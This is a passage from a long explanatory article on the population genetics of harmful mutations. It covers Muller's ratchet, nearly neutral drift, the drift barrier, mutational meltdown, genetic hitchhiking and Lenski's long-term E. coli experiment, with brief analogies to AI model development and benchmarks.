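If ρ is below 1, the usual size of the class is N(1 − ρ). There is also a critical size, 1/(s − U), below which chance outweighs selection and the class tends to die out quickly. The distance between the two determines how safe the class is. In a population of 10,000 with s = 0.02:

| U | ρ | Usual size of the best class | Critical size |
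|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 0.015 | 0.75 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 0.018 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | – |

Igelbrink and colleagues proved that when the usual size is far above the critical size in a large population, the clicks form a Poisson process, meaning they occur at random at a constant average rate. The probability of a click in the next thousand generations is the same whether the last one was recent or long ago, so a long quiet period does not mean the ratchet has stopped. They also found an explicit formula for the average time between clicks, which grows roughly exponentially with N × U for a given ρ.

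A proof is possible here because the delay does not matter. Members of the best class have the same advantage over every individual outside it, so the future of the class depends only on its present size. Igelbrink and colleagues also had to show that one click does not immediately cause another. While the old best class dies out, mutation still moves enough of its members into the next class to keep that class well above the critical size. They note that no one has yet found a complete and rigorous solution for the rate in Haigh's version.

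### Tests in viruses and bacteria

Lin Chao tested the ratchet in 1990 with phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. Until then, biologists had documented the ratchet experimentally only in ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms. The phi6 genome has about 13,500 symbols, and *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) reports error rates that imply one copy in 15 to 27 has a new mutation.

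Chao spread the virus over a layer of bacteria. Each virus particle killed the bacteria around it, leaving a clear spot, or plaque, that contained its descendants. He picked one plaque at random, spread its viruses over fresh bacteria, and repeated this for 40 transfers in each of 20 lineages. Every transfer reduced the population to a single individual, and because the choice was random, a mutant that formed a plaque was as likely as any other virus on the plate to found the next generation. By the end, the lineages had lost an average of 22 per cent of their fitness, which he measured as growth relative to the original virus.

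A later experiment by Christina Burch and colleagues, published in 2007, also found a decline in fitness. According to Singhal and colleagues, models with only harmful mutations fitted the data better than models based on beneficial ones, and mutations with small effects were more common than those with large effects. When Burch's team sequenced the viruses, some lineages had more mutations than measured drops in fitness, so some mutations were either harmless or did too little damage to measure.

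These experiments support the assumption that harmful mutations outweigh improvements and reversals when selection is weak. They do not test the formulas for n0 or the click rate. With a single founder per transfer, any mutation in that founder passes to the whole lineage at once, so there is no best class of 67 individuals that slowly drifts to extinction. Selection acted only while the particles in a plaque were multiplying. Also, when two phi6 viruses infect the same cell, they can exchange parts of their genomes, which violates one condition for the ratchet. Turner and Chao (2024), in *Microbe Profile*, report that such exchanges can produce offspring fitter than either parent.

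In 1996 Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes tested whether the ratchet also operates outside RNA viruses, which mutate unusually often. They used *Salmonella typhimurium*, a bacterium with a DNA genome and a much lower mutation rate, and grew 444 lineages, repeatedly restarting each from a single cell. After about 1,700 generations, 1 per cent of the lineages grew visibly more slowly than the original strain.

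Few lineages showed an obvious loss of growth, both because the bacterium copies its DNA accurately and because the test was crude. Andersson and Hughes estimated 0.3 to 1.5 mutations per billion DNA letters per generation. In a genome of nearly five million letters, that is 2 to 13 mutations per lineage over the whole experiment. Most lineages had therefore mutated without an obvious loss of growth.

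Some lineages could no longer make one or more of the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The growth test did not reveal this because the bacteria lived on a rich medium that supplied all of them. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* reports that a close relative needs all of 59 genes to make the full set of amino acids. Mutation disables each gene about once in one to ten million generations. Without selection, between 1 and 10 per cent of lineages would therefore lose the ability to make at least one amino acid within 1,700 generations.

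Yet most strains of *E. coli* in nature can still make all 20 amino acids, although the species reproduces asexually. The *Salmonella* result is evidence of what happens under extreme bottlenecks, and its rate of decay doesn't apply to large natural populations, where selection is stronger and bacteria can acquire genes from each other.

Researchers have since found similar declines in several animal viruses, including HIV and foot-and-mouth disease virus, and in yeast. Lafforgue, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024), in *How to survive the mutational meltdown*, varied the size of the bottleneck. They used tobacco etch virus, which causes small separate lesions on quinoa leaves, and kept ten lineages under each of three conditions. They measured fitness by counting how many tobacco plants the virus could infect.

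Lineages that passed through a single lesion at each transfer became less infectious, while those that passed through 20 pooled lesions stayed about the same. The team fitted a simulation to the data and estimated that one to five virus particles start a lesion, so the pooled lineages had between 20 and 100 founders per transfer. That many founders were enough to prevent a measurable decline during the experiment.

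The remaining ten lineages also passed through a single lesion, but between bottlenecks the virus multiplied to large numbers in a tobacco plant. These lineages became more infectious. Lafforgue and colleagues attribute the gain to the large populations, in which selection has more variants to act on. They consider the change of host unimportant, but they also measured infectivity in tobacco. Only these lineages had to infect tobacco to survive, so part of their advantage may come from selection for that ability. The comparison between one lesion and twenty does not have this problem, because both groups grew only in quinoa between transfers.

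## Nearly neutral mutations, the drift barrier and mutational meltdown

The number of founders a lineage needs to avoid decline depends on how harmful its mutations are. A formula by Motoo Kimura relates population size to the harm done by a single mutation, even one whose effect is too small for any experiment to measure.

### The probability of fixation

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated how likely a new mutation is to reach fixation. He worked mainly with organisms that have two copies of each gene, but his method also holds for haploid organisms, which have one. In a haploid population of N individuals, a mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s reaches fixation with probability

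(e^(2s) − 1) / (e^(2Ns) − 1).

To derive this, let x be the mutation's current share of the population and P(x) its probability of eventual fixation.

1. Selection reduces x by s × x(1 − x) per generation on average.
2. Random sampling adds a fluctuation with variance x(1 − x)/N.
3. The probability of fixation today must equal the average of the possible probabilities one generation later. For small changes, this requires that −s × x(1 − x) × P′ + x(1 − x)/(2N) × P″ = 0, where P′ and P″ are the first and second derivatives of P. The factor x(1 − x) cancels, which leaves P″ = 2Ns × P′.
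4. A mutation that nobody carries cannot spread, so P(0) = 0, and one that everybody carries has already reached fixation, so P(1) = 1. The solution is P(x) = (e^(2Nsx) − 1) / (e^(2Ns) − 1). A single new mutant has x = 1/N, which gives the formula.

As s approaches zero, the result approaches 1/N. This is because one of the N individuals will be the ancestor of the whole later population, and the carrier of a mutation with no effect is as likely to be that ancestor as any other individual.

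| N | Neutral mutation | Mutation with s = 0.01 | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 in 100 billion | 0.000004% |

A mutation that reduces fitness by 1 per cent is almost as likely as a neutral one to take over a population of ten, but 24 million times less likely than a neutral one to take over a population of a thousand.

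### When selection has almost no effect

When s is small, the fixation probability relative to that of a neutral mutation depends only on the product Ns. The ratio is

2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1),

which is 90 per cent at Ns = 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.5, 31 per cent at 1, 7 per cent at 2 and 0.05 per cent at 5. Selection therefore makes little difference when Ns is well below 1, and it is close to a complete barrier when Ns is above about 5. A mutation with s = 0.0001 is practically neutral in a population of 1,000 and almost never reaches fixation in one of 100,000.

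In 1973, Tomoko Ohta proposed the nearly neutral theory, which *Revisiting Ohta 1973* (Sridhar, 2020) describes as an extension of Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution to slightly harmful mutations. Whether a mutation is nearly neutral depends on the size of the population as well as on the mutation, so a species whose numbers fall starts to accumulate slightly harmful mutations that selection used to remove.

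By contrast, population size does not affect how fast strictly neutral mutations accumulate. If each individual has on average m new neutral mutations, a population of N individuals produces N × m of them per generation. Each has a 1/N chance of reaching fixation, so on average m become fixed per generation, whatever N is.

For harmful mutations the two effects do not cancel. These mutations reach fixation at the rate U multiplied by the ratio above, and each one lowers fitness by s. Mutations near the boundary do the most long-term damage, with the maximum at about Ns = 0.8. In a population of 100 with U = 0.001, mutations with s = 0.008 lower fitness by about 3 per cent in 10,000 generations. Mutations with s = 0.0001 accumulate more than twice as fast, but each is so mild that the loss is only 0.1 per cent. With s = 0.05 the loss is 0.02 per cent, because hardly any mutations reach fixation.

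These calculations treat each mutation as if it were the only one in the population. Gabriel and colleagues note that this is reasonable in an asexual population if N × U is much smaller than 1. Each mutation then usually disappears or becomes fixed before the next one arises, and every fixation is a click of Muller's ratchet.

The formula can be badly wrong when many mutations are present at once. For N = 10,000 and s = 0.02, it gives a fixation probability of practically zero, yet with U = 0.1 the ratchet clicks regularly. Nearly all later generations descend from the 67 or so individuals in the least-loaded class, so the relevant population size is much closer to 67 than to 10,000, and 67 × 0.02 is only 1.3.

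Recombination slows the ratchet but does not solve the problem of nearly neutral mutations. In *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (2026), Mawass, Matheson and colleagues point out that some harmful mutations are too mild for selection to remove reliably even in large sexual populations, an effect that some biologists call Ohta's ratchet. Exact reversals of these mutations would eventually halt the resulting decline in fitness, but in vertebrates only after fitness had fallen to roughly e^(−100) of a mutation-free individual's. Alexey Kondrashov asked in the title of a 1995 paper why we have not died 100 times over. The most convincing answer, according to Mawass and colleagues, is that beneficial mutations with larger effects offset many slightly harmful ones.

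### The drift barrier

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why natural selection had not reduced mutation rates to zero, since most mutations with an effect are harmful. Michael Lynch answered by applying Ohta's reasoning to the accuracy of copying. Selection improves accuracy until the next improvement is too small to outweigh chance, a limit Lynch calls the drift barrier.

Suppose a better repair enzyme lowers U by a small amount d in an asexual population. Mean fitness at balance is e^(−U), so descendants with the enzyme end up fitter than the rest by a fraction of about d. Selection favours them reliably only if N × d is well above 1.

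In a population of 1,000 with U = 0.1, an enzyme that prevents a tenth of all harmful mutations has an advantage of 0.01, so N × d is 10. Once U has fallen to 0.001, even an enzyme that prevented every harmful mutation would have an advantage of only 0.001, and N × d would be 1. Selection can therefore lower U to about 1/N, but not much further. At that point, selection also fails to remove mutations that make copying slightly worse, so accuracy stops improving well before it is perfect.

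The barrier is higher in sexual species because recombination separates the gene for the better enzyme from the undamaged genes it has protected. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Lynch (2012) places the barrier at an advantage of 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size.

If this explanation is right, species with large populations should copy their DNA more accurately. Humans have about 12 new mutations per billion DNA letters per generation, a single-celled green alga has about 1, and the ciliate *Tetrahymena thermophila* has less than 0.01 in the nucleus it passes to sexual offspring. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reports that mutation rates per letter fall as effective population size rises.

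Mutation rates per letter also fall as the amount of coding DNA rises. The theory predicts this because selection acts on U, the number of harmful mutations across the whole genome, and a genome with more working letters must have a lower error rate per letter to keep U the same. Some single-celled organisms with large genomes and large populations copy their DNA more accurately than bacteria do.

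Lynch, Ali and colleagues report the same two trends within all major groups of organisms. Using rates measured in 14 species, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues found a similar relationship between population size and the rate of errors that add or drop DNA letters (*Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, 2016).

The evidence has a statistical weakness. Biologists usually estimate effective population size by dividing the genetic variation in a species by its mutation rate. If the measured mutation rate is too high, the estimate of population size is too low, which strengthens the apparent trend. Such errors are unlikely to explain thousandfold differences, but they matter when comparing similar species. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* describes it as unclear whether the drift barrier explains the differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates,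 whose effective population sizes differ much less.

The main alternative is that proofreading and repair take too much energy and time for selection to favor greater accuracy. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists these demands among the factors that shape the mutation rate. If they alone set the rate, selection would stop improving accuracy even in an infinite population.

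An experiment with haploid asexual populations shows that cells' normal mutation rate is not the lowest physically possible. The researchers disabled one of the main repair systems in some populations, in a way that mutation could not reverse. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that lower mutation rates soon evolved anyway, through changes elsewhere in the cell. The result does not settle whether drift or the disadvantages of greater accuracy normally keep cells from evolving a lower rate.

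According to the same paper, selection in cells with several layers of error correction acts on the total error rate, so when one layer improves, small defects in the others matter less and can accumulate. Adding a layer may therefore reduce errors by less in the long run than it does at first.

### Mutational meltdown

Lynch, Burger and colleagues (1993), in *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations*, let the population in Haigh's model shrink as its members become less fit. Each adult has R offspring, and an offspring with n mutations survives with probability (1 − s)^n. If more offspring survive than the K that the environment can support, a random K of them become the next generation of adults.

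A population that starts without mutations goes through three phases.

1. At first its members are nearly identical, so selection has few differences to act on and mutations accumulate quickly. With U = 1 and s = 0.025, this lasts about 60 generations and reduces average survival to a little over 40 per cent.
2. Selection then removes some of the new mutations, and the rest accumulate at a steady rate. The population stays at K because there are still more surviving offspring than places.
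3. When average survival falls below 1/R, adults no longer replace themselves. The population shrinks, and drift becomes stronger. Mutations that selection used to remove now reach fixation and reduce survival further. The rate of accumulation approaches U, as if there were no selection, and the population dies out.

The third phase is the mutational meltdown, when the population starts to shrink. Before then, counting adults would not reveal the decline in survival. In a species with 500 offspring per adult, average survival can fall by 99.8 per cent before the population shrinks.

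Loewe and Lamatsch (2008), in *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, used 500 as the maximum number of offspring, Rmax, for the Amazon molly, an all-female fish. They give the number of clicks needed to start a meltdown as

log(1/Rmax) / log(1 − s).

Each click multiplies survival by 1 − s, and the formula gives the number of clicks needed to reduce survival from 1 to 1/Rmax. With s = 0.02, that is about 308 clicks. With only 10 offspring per adult, it still takes 114, because the number of clicks depends on the logarithm of Rmax. The formula slightly overestimates the number because it leaves out the mutation load. With U = 0.1, the load lowers average survival by as much as five clicks would, so the meltdown starts after about 303 clicks.

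Loewe and Lamatsch estimate the time to extinction by multiplying the number of clicks by the average time between them. They leave out the meltdown itself because it is so fast. In the model of Lynch and colleagues, the length of the meltdown grows only with the logarithm of K.

A large population offers little protection if U is high. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues with U = 1 and s = 0.025, increasing K from 32 to 2,048 lengthened the time to extinction by only about 50 per cent. At balance, individuals would carry an average of 40 mutations, and a share of e^(−40), or about four in a billion billion, would carry none. No real population is large enough to contain a mutation-free individual, so the ratchet never stops. Selection still removed about 42 per cent of new mutations in a population of 100, and 67 per cent in one of 10,000.

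The time to extinction also varied little between runs, with a standard deviation less than a tenth of the mean in all but the smallest populations. Individual clicks are random, but extinction requires so many that the randomness largely averages out. Lynch and colleagues concluded that a strictly asexual lineage with these mutation rates is very unlikely to last more than a few thousand generations, unless it is large enough for helpful mutations to arise in time.

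Mutations of intermediate harm lead to extinction fastest. Gabriel and colleagues simulated populations of eight with U = 0.01, in which every parent had plenty of offspring:

| Fitness cost per mutation (s) | Mean generations to extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | 20,804 |
| 0.28 | 2,598 |
| 0.10 | 1,295 |
| 0.01 | 5,609 |

The shortest time is at s = 0.10, where Ns is 0.8, the same value at which the fixation formula predicts the fastest loss of fitness. Partial repair can therefore harm a lineage. If a repair system reduced the fitness lost per mutation from 46 to 10 per cent, every affected individual would benefit, but the lineage would last only a sixteenth as long. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that asexual organisms may do better to leave certain kinds of damage unrepaired unless they can repair it almost perfectly.

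These models contain no beneficial mutations. Mawass and colleagues added them and found a second feedback, which they call mutational drought. A smaller population fixes fewer beneficial mutations, so fewer harmful fixations are offset and the population shrinks further. They studied sexual populations just large enough to persist and calculated how a small drop in numbers would affect both kinds of fixation. In a stable environment, the loss of beneficial fixations mattered 85 per cent as much as the increase in harmful ones. It mattered more than that increase when the environment also changed, even if the change reduced fitness by only 10 per cent over about 6,000 generations. The extinction of a small population is therefore not in itself evidence of meltdown.

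### Experiments that remove selection

Mutation-accumulation experiments measure how fast mutation alone reduces fitness. Researchers start each generation of a line from one randomly chosen offspring and keep the organisms in conditions where even weak individuals can reproduce. Chao's virus lineages and the *Salmonella* lineages were experiments of this type. With N = 1, Kimura's formula gives a fixation probability of 1 for every value of s. Selection still acts only on mutations that prevent reproduction or that affect fitness while a colony grows between transfers. Developers who built each AI model from the previous one without comparing alternatives would be running the same kind of experiment.

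Muller ran the first such experiments on fruit flies in the 1920s. Flies reproduce sexually, so later experimenters used an altered chromosome to keep recombination from breaking up the one they were studying. Terumi Mukai, building on work by A. J. Bateman, used this method in 1964 to follow the second chromosome. The calculation that turns such measurements into mutation rates is named after both men.

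If each line gains U mutations per generation on average, and each mutation lowers fitness by s, the average fitness of the lines falls by U × s per generation. Some lines happen to gain more mutations than others, so the variance in fitness between them grows by U × s² per generation. Dividing the growth in variance by the fall in average fitness gives s, and dividing the square of the fall by the growth in variance gives U.

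For example, if average fitness falls by 0.01 per generation and the variance grows by 0.0002, then s is 0.02 and U is 0.5. The method assumes that all mutations are equally harmful. If they are not, it overestimates s and underestimates U, because a few severe mutations account for most of the variance.

Lynch and colleagues reviewed the data available in 1993 and concluded that most organisms have at least about one new harmful mutation per generation, to within a factor of ten. They expected fitness to fall by roughly 1 per cent per generation without selection, which would halve it in about 69 generations. The fitness of Chao's viruses fell by about 0.6 per cent per transfer, although each transfer included several rounds of infection.

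Later estimates vary widely. For fruit flies they range from 0.02 to 1.2 harmful mutations per generation. For the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a 1997 estimate was 0.0026 and a later one 0.015. Part of the disagreement comes from the method. The figure of 1.2 comes from a direct estimate based on DNA, whereas fitness tests tend to give low values because they miss mutations with very small effects, which may be the majority. These nearly neutral mutations are also the hardest for selection to remove.

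Meltdown is harder to produce in the laboratory. Clifford Zeyl and colleagues tried to do so with yeast in 2001, using two strains that were genetically alike except that one mutated about a hundred times as often. They kept 12 populations of each strain at an effective size of about 250 for roughly 2,900 generations. Every day they transferred a fixed fraction of each culture, so a population that grew more slowly also became smaller.

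Two of the 24 populations died out, both from the strain with the high mutation rate. One of them had a major drop in fitness just before. When the researchers restarted this population from a sample frozen after the drop, it died out every time, but it survived when they used a sample from before the drop. This is direct evidence of a meltdown, because it shows that the extinction came from an inherited change and not a laboratory accident. The 12 populations with a normal mutation rate did not shrink, and on average they became fitter. A population of 250 was evidently large enough for selection to spread beneficial mutations and remove the more harmful ones.

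*Tetrahymena* lines that pass through repeated bottlenecks die out much faster than lines of yeast or bacteria. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* reports 1.25 extinctions per bottleneck, compared with 0.01 and 0.06 in the yeast and bacteria experiments. This is surprising because *Tetrahymena* has one of the lowest known mutation rates, but that rate applies to the nucleus it reserves for sexual reproduction. A second nucleus runs the cell and distributes its chromosomes unevenly when the cell divides. The paper considers gains and losses of whole chromosomes a more plausible cause of the extinctions than small copying errors alone, which suggests that a lineage can decay even when it copies its DNA almost perfectly.

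### How the five processes differ

Of these processes, only mutation load involves no continuing loss. The others differ in what causes selection to fail and in how much a larger population helps.

| Process | Cause | Dependence on N | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation load | New harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes them | None; it exists even in an infinite population | Average fitness stays below that of the best type |
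| Error threshold | Copying errors cancel the best type's limited advantage | Weak | The best type disappears, but the population may survive |
| Muller's ratchet | Chance removes the least-loaded class, and without recombination nothing rebuilds it | Strong, often exponential when clicks are rare | Fitness falls step by step |
| Nearly neutral drift | Each mutation does too little harm for selection to outweigh chance | Strong; the boundary lies near s = 1/N | Mild harm accumulates, even with recombination |
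| Mutational meltdown | Falling fitness shrinks the population, which strengthens drift | N itself falls; a larger starting population delays the process | Extinction |

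## Harmful mutations carried along by improvements

Most of the models so far describe lineages that can only get worse, but real lineages also improve, which gives harmful mutations another way to reach fixation. When an asexual individual with a beneficial mutation leaves many descendants, its harmful mutations spread along with the beneficial one. Biologists call this genetic hitchhiking.

### How much harm an improvement can carry

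Suppose a variant has one mutation that raises fitness by a fraction b and another that lowers it by s. Selection acts on the sum of these effects, so the variant tends to spread if b is greater than s. According to *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, harmful mutations can hitchhike with beneficial ones as long as the genotype's net effect on fitness is positive.

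For example, take a population of 10,000 in which one individual has three harmful mutations that each lower fitness by 1 per cent. This individual then gains a mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent. Compared with individuals that have none of the four mutations, its fitness is

1.10 × 0.99³ = 1.067.

*The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* explains that a rare beneficial mutation reaches fixation with a probability of about twice its advantage. The three harmful mutations therefore reduce the variant's chance of fixation from about 20 per cent to 13 per cent. If the variant succeeds, the whole population carries all three after about 280 generations. Without the improvement, none of them would have had a realistic chance of fixation in a population this large.

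Average fitness has now risen by 6.7 per cent instead of 10, and anyone measuring it would see only an improvement. Selection can no longer remove the three mutations, because every individual carries them. This can happen even in populations where Muller's ratchet almost never clicks.

The variant would still have a very small advantage with nine such mutations, but none with ten. *Interference effects of deleterious and beneficial mutations in large asexual populations* (2018) gives the general limit as b/s harmful mutations. The same limit holds in a population at mutation-selection balance. Competitors there are weaker because they carry mutations too, but the variant's offspring keep acquiring new ones, and the two effects cancel. The average individual at balance carries U/s mutations, which is over the limit whenever U is greater than b. Most improvements then arise in individuals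 with too many harmful mutations for the improvement to spread.

### Why faster adaptation fixes more harm

In the models of genetic drift, a larger population fixes fewer and milder harmful mutations. Good and Desai (2014) showed in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations* that the opposite can be true in an adapting population. They call the beneficial mutations drivers and the harmful ones passengers.

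The reason is that selection needs about 1/s generations to remove a harmful mutation. If the next driver arises within that time, it may arise in an individual that carries the mutation. Let T be the average number of generations between successful drivers. For mutations much milder than the drivers are beneficial, Good and Desai's formula says that they accumulate at a fraction of about

1 / (1 + sT)

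of the rate of neutral mutations. More individuals produce more drivers, which makes T shorter. The table assumes that one birth in a billion brings a mutation with b = 0.01, and it follows harmful mutations with s = 0.0001.

| Population size | Generations between successful drivers (T) | Accumulation of the harmful mutations, relative to neutral ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
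| 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 67% |

Drift alone would fix practically none of these mutations in any of the three populations.

In a population of a hundred million, a driver would arise every 500 generations but take about 2,900 generations to spread, so several would be spreading at once. Without recombination, beneficial mutations in different individuals cannot combine in one descendant, so their carriers compete until one lineage displaces the others, a process called clonal interference. The winning lineage sometimes has the single best mutation and sometimes has collected several moderately beneficial ones.

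Competition is between whole genomes. If the variant with the 10 per cent gain and three 1 per cent losses competes with one that has an 8 per cent gain and no losses, the second is fitter and will probably win. The population then loses the larger improvement.

Clonal interference also stops T from getting much shorter. The relevant time becomes the number of generations until the fitness of today's best individuals is merely average, which is roughly

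(1/b) × ln(b/U_b),

where U_b is the rate of beneficial mutations per genome. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. With b = 0.01 and U_b = 0.00001, the result is about 690 generations, so mutations with s well below 1/690, or 0.14 per cent, accumulate almost as if they were neutral. In a population of ten million, drift alone would put that boundary at about one part in ten million.

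This does not make adaptation self-defeating. Good and Desai point out that the effect requires strongly beneficial drivers, and that harmful mutations still make up a falling share of all fixed mutations as populations grow. They estimated that in laboratory yeast populations of about 100,000, harmful mutations would start to slow adaptation only at a rate of about one per hundred cell divisions, roughly ten times yeast's total mutation rate.

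Yeast experiments have given different results on how often hitchhiking mutations are harmful. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, describes one experiment in which clearly harmful mutations reached fixation in populations without recombination. Another team measured the effects of 116 hitchhiking mutations and found about 3 per cent significantly harmful. Only one of these lowered fitness by more than 1 per cent. About 80 per cent of the 116 appeared neutral.

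*Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* offers a way to reconcile the two. It estimates that 88 per cent of mutations are harmful but reduce growth by less than 1 per cent, too little for common tests to detect in a single mutation. Twenty mutations that each lowered fitness by 0.2 per cent would all appear neutral in such tests, but together they would lower it by 4 per cent. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the estimated effects of new mutations in general, not on a more sensitive test of the 116 hitchhikers.

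### Lenski's twelve populations

The longest test of these ideas is an experiment that the microbiologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestral strain. They live in flasks of shaken liquid at 37 °C, with a little glucose as the only food that the ancestor can use. Every day, the researchers move one hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, where it doubles between six and seven times. Each population ranges from about five million to five hundred million cells. The bacteria do not exchange genes. Frozen samples let researchers compare them with their ancestors.

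After 20,000 generations, the bacteria were about 70 per cent fitter than their ancestor when the two competed for glucose, and their fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations.

Six of the twelve populations lost part of their DNA repair and became mutators, with mutation rates up to about a hundred times as high. A broken repair gene can hitchhike because its carriers are more likely to produce the next beneficial mutation. The mutators adapted slightly faster than the other populations but collected far more mutations. By generation 40,000, one of them had 627 single-letter changes, of which 513 altered a protein.

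### Genomes that decay while fitness rises

Couce, Caudwell and colleagues (2017), in *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment*, asked how far selection had determined which mutations the mutators kept. They recorded whether each possible single-letter change in the protein-coding genes had occurred, then looked for factors that predicted which ones occurred.

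Some of the predictors reflect biases in how mutations arise, such as certain DNA letters being more likely to mutate next to certain neighbours. Others reflect selection, such as whether a change alters a protein, how much damage it is likely to do, and whether the cell needs the gene. If selection had removed harmful changes, the remaining changes should mostly be mild.

For comparison, Couce and colleagues also applied the same analysis to two natural strains of *E. coli* that had separated more than 20 million years ago, and to *E. coli* mutators from mutation-accumulation experiments, which almost eliminate selection.

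| Bacteria | Mutation rate | Selection | Explained by mutational biases | Explained by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural strains | Low | Strong | 12% | 87% |
| Mutation-accumulation lines | High | Almost none | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Lenski's mutators | High | Strong | 97.3% | 2.6% |

The genomes of Lenski's mutators look almost as if they had evolved without selection, although millions of cells competed in every flask and fitness was rising. Couce and colleagues attribute this to hitchhiking, in which each successful beneficial mutation carried a large group of other mutations with it, so selection had little chance to act on them separately.

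An alternative explanation is that bacteria in a glucose flask need only a small part of their genome, so most mutations do no harm there. To test this, the team repeated the analysis on the 544 genes that are essential or nearly essential in the flask. The share explained by a mutation's effect on the protein rose to 13.6 per cent, but mutational biases still explained 85.6 per cent.

These percentages are shares of the variation that the statistical model could explain, not counts of harmful mutations. In Lenski's mutators, the model could explain at most 0.25% of the total variation, because only a few thousand of the millions of possible changes had occurred. Many of the hitchhikers may be harmless. The populations with normal mutation rates had too few mutations for the same test, so the result applies only to mutators.

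### The loss of unused abilities

The ancestor could grow on many foods that the flasks never contained. Its descendants could have lost some of these abilities in two main ways. One is a trade-off, where a mutation that improves growth on glucose impairs growth on another food, so selection causes the loss. The other is mutation accumulation, where mutations in unused genes make no difference in the flask and spread by drift or hitchhiking.

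The explanations make different predictions. Trade-offs should appear early, when adaptation is fastest, and in many populations at once, because similar beneficial mutations tend to occur in each. Accumulated damage should appear slowly and at random, and should be greatest in mutators.

In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski published a test of these predictions over the first 20,000 generations, using commercial plates that measure respiration on 95 carbon sources. Many populations had lost the same abilities, and most losses came early, as Cooper recounts in *The Origins of Specialization* (2014). The mutators tended to do worse, but the difference was not significant. At the normal rate of about one mutation per thousand cell divisions, a population would fix only about 20 neutral mutations in 20,000 generations, too few to disable the same functions repeatedly. Cooper and Lenski concluded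 that trade-offs were the main cause.

Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx reached a different conclusion in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (2014). They repeated the respiration test and found that the evolved bacteria scored worse than the ancestor even on glucose, the food to which they had adapted. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired but did not grow. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in well-mixed cultures with nearly the same medium as Lenski's flasks. They mostly chose foods on which the earlier test had shown widespread losses.

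| Bacteria | Cases of faster growth than the ancestor | Cases of slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate, 20,000 generations | 118 | 58 |
| Mutators, 20,000 generations | 47 | 41 |
| Normal mutation rate, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations, both the mutators and the other bacteria had more gains than losses. By 50,000, the mutators had three times as many losses as gains, while the other bacteria still had more gains.

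Five of the seven mutator strains had become worse on essentially every alternative food. Of the two exceptions, one had become a mutator late, and the other belonged to a lineage that feeds on the contents of dead cells. That lineage had a use for other foods, so selection could preserve its ability to digest them.

Leiby and Marx found further evidence by growing the bacteria at 30 °C instead of 37 °C. Random changes tend to make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can partly compensate for this. At the lower temperature, growth recovered in 35 of the 61 cases in which a mutator from generation 50,000 had completely lost the ability to grow on a food, compared with only 6 of 23 such cases in the other bacteria. The mutators from generation 20,000 showed no special sensitivity to temperature, so the later mutators' sensitivity probably came from their accumulated mutations and not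 from the broken repair gene itself.

The dispute was partly about time. The review *The problem of mediocre generalists* suggests that the difference between mutators and other lineages was not yet apparent at 20,000 generations. The choice of test also mattered, because measurements of respiration and growth gave opposite results for bacteria from the same generation.

Trade-offs did play a part. Every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and many grew worse on maltose. In 2014 Cooper accepted that both processes had shaped the bacteria, and that trade-offs were fewer than he and Lenski had thought. Leiby and Marx acknowledged that only experiments with individual mutations could show what caused each loss. The finding in the title of *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* supports their view.

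A high mutation rate does not always lead to such losses. *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli* describes other *E. coli* mutators that adapted to a single food, either lactate or glycerol, and were then tested on 95 other foods. The lactate mutators improved on 42 of these, compared with 32 for bacteria with normal repair. This resembles the pattern at 20,000 generations in Lenski's experiment, when the mutators still had slightly more gains than losses.

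The mutators grew slightly better on glucose than the other populations, even as most of them were losing the ability to live on almost anything else. Rising fitness in one environment, whether a flask or a benchmark, is therefore weak evidence about functions that the environment doesn't test.

It does not show that those functions are decaying either, since many of them improved. Leiby and Marx expected the bacteria to do worst on the foods digested least like glucose. They measured this similarity with a computer model of the cell's reactions, and it did not predict which abilities the bacteria would lose.

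## What stops or reverses the decay

A lineage can avoid steady decline by gaining fitness faster than harmful mutations reduce it, as Lenski's mutators did. Other processes undo the damage or make it self-limiting. Proofreading lowers the error rate, but it neither reverses mutations the lineage already carries nor makes the damage self-limiting.

### Recombination

Two damaged genomes rarely have faults in the same places. Suppose one haploid parent has faulty copies of genes 1, 2 and 3, and another has faulty copies of 4, 5 and 6. If the two genomes swap everything after gene 3, one resulting genome has six intact genes and the other has six faulty ones.

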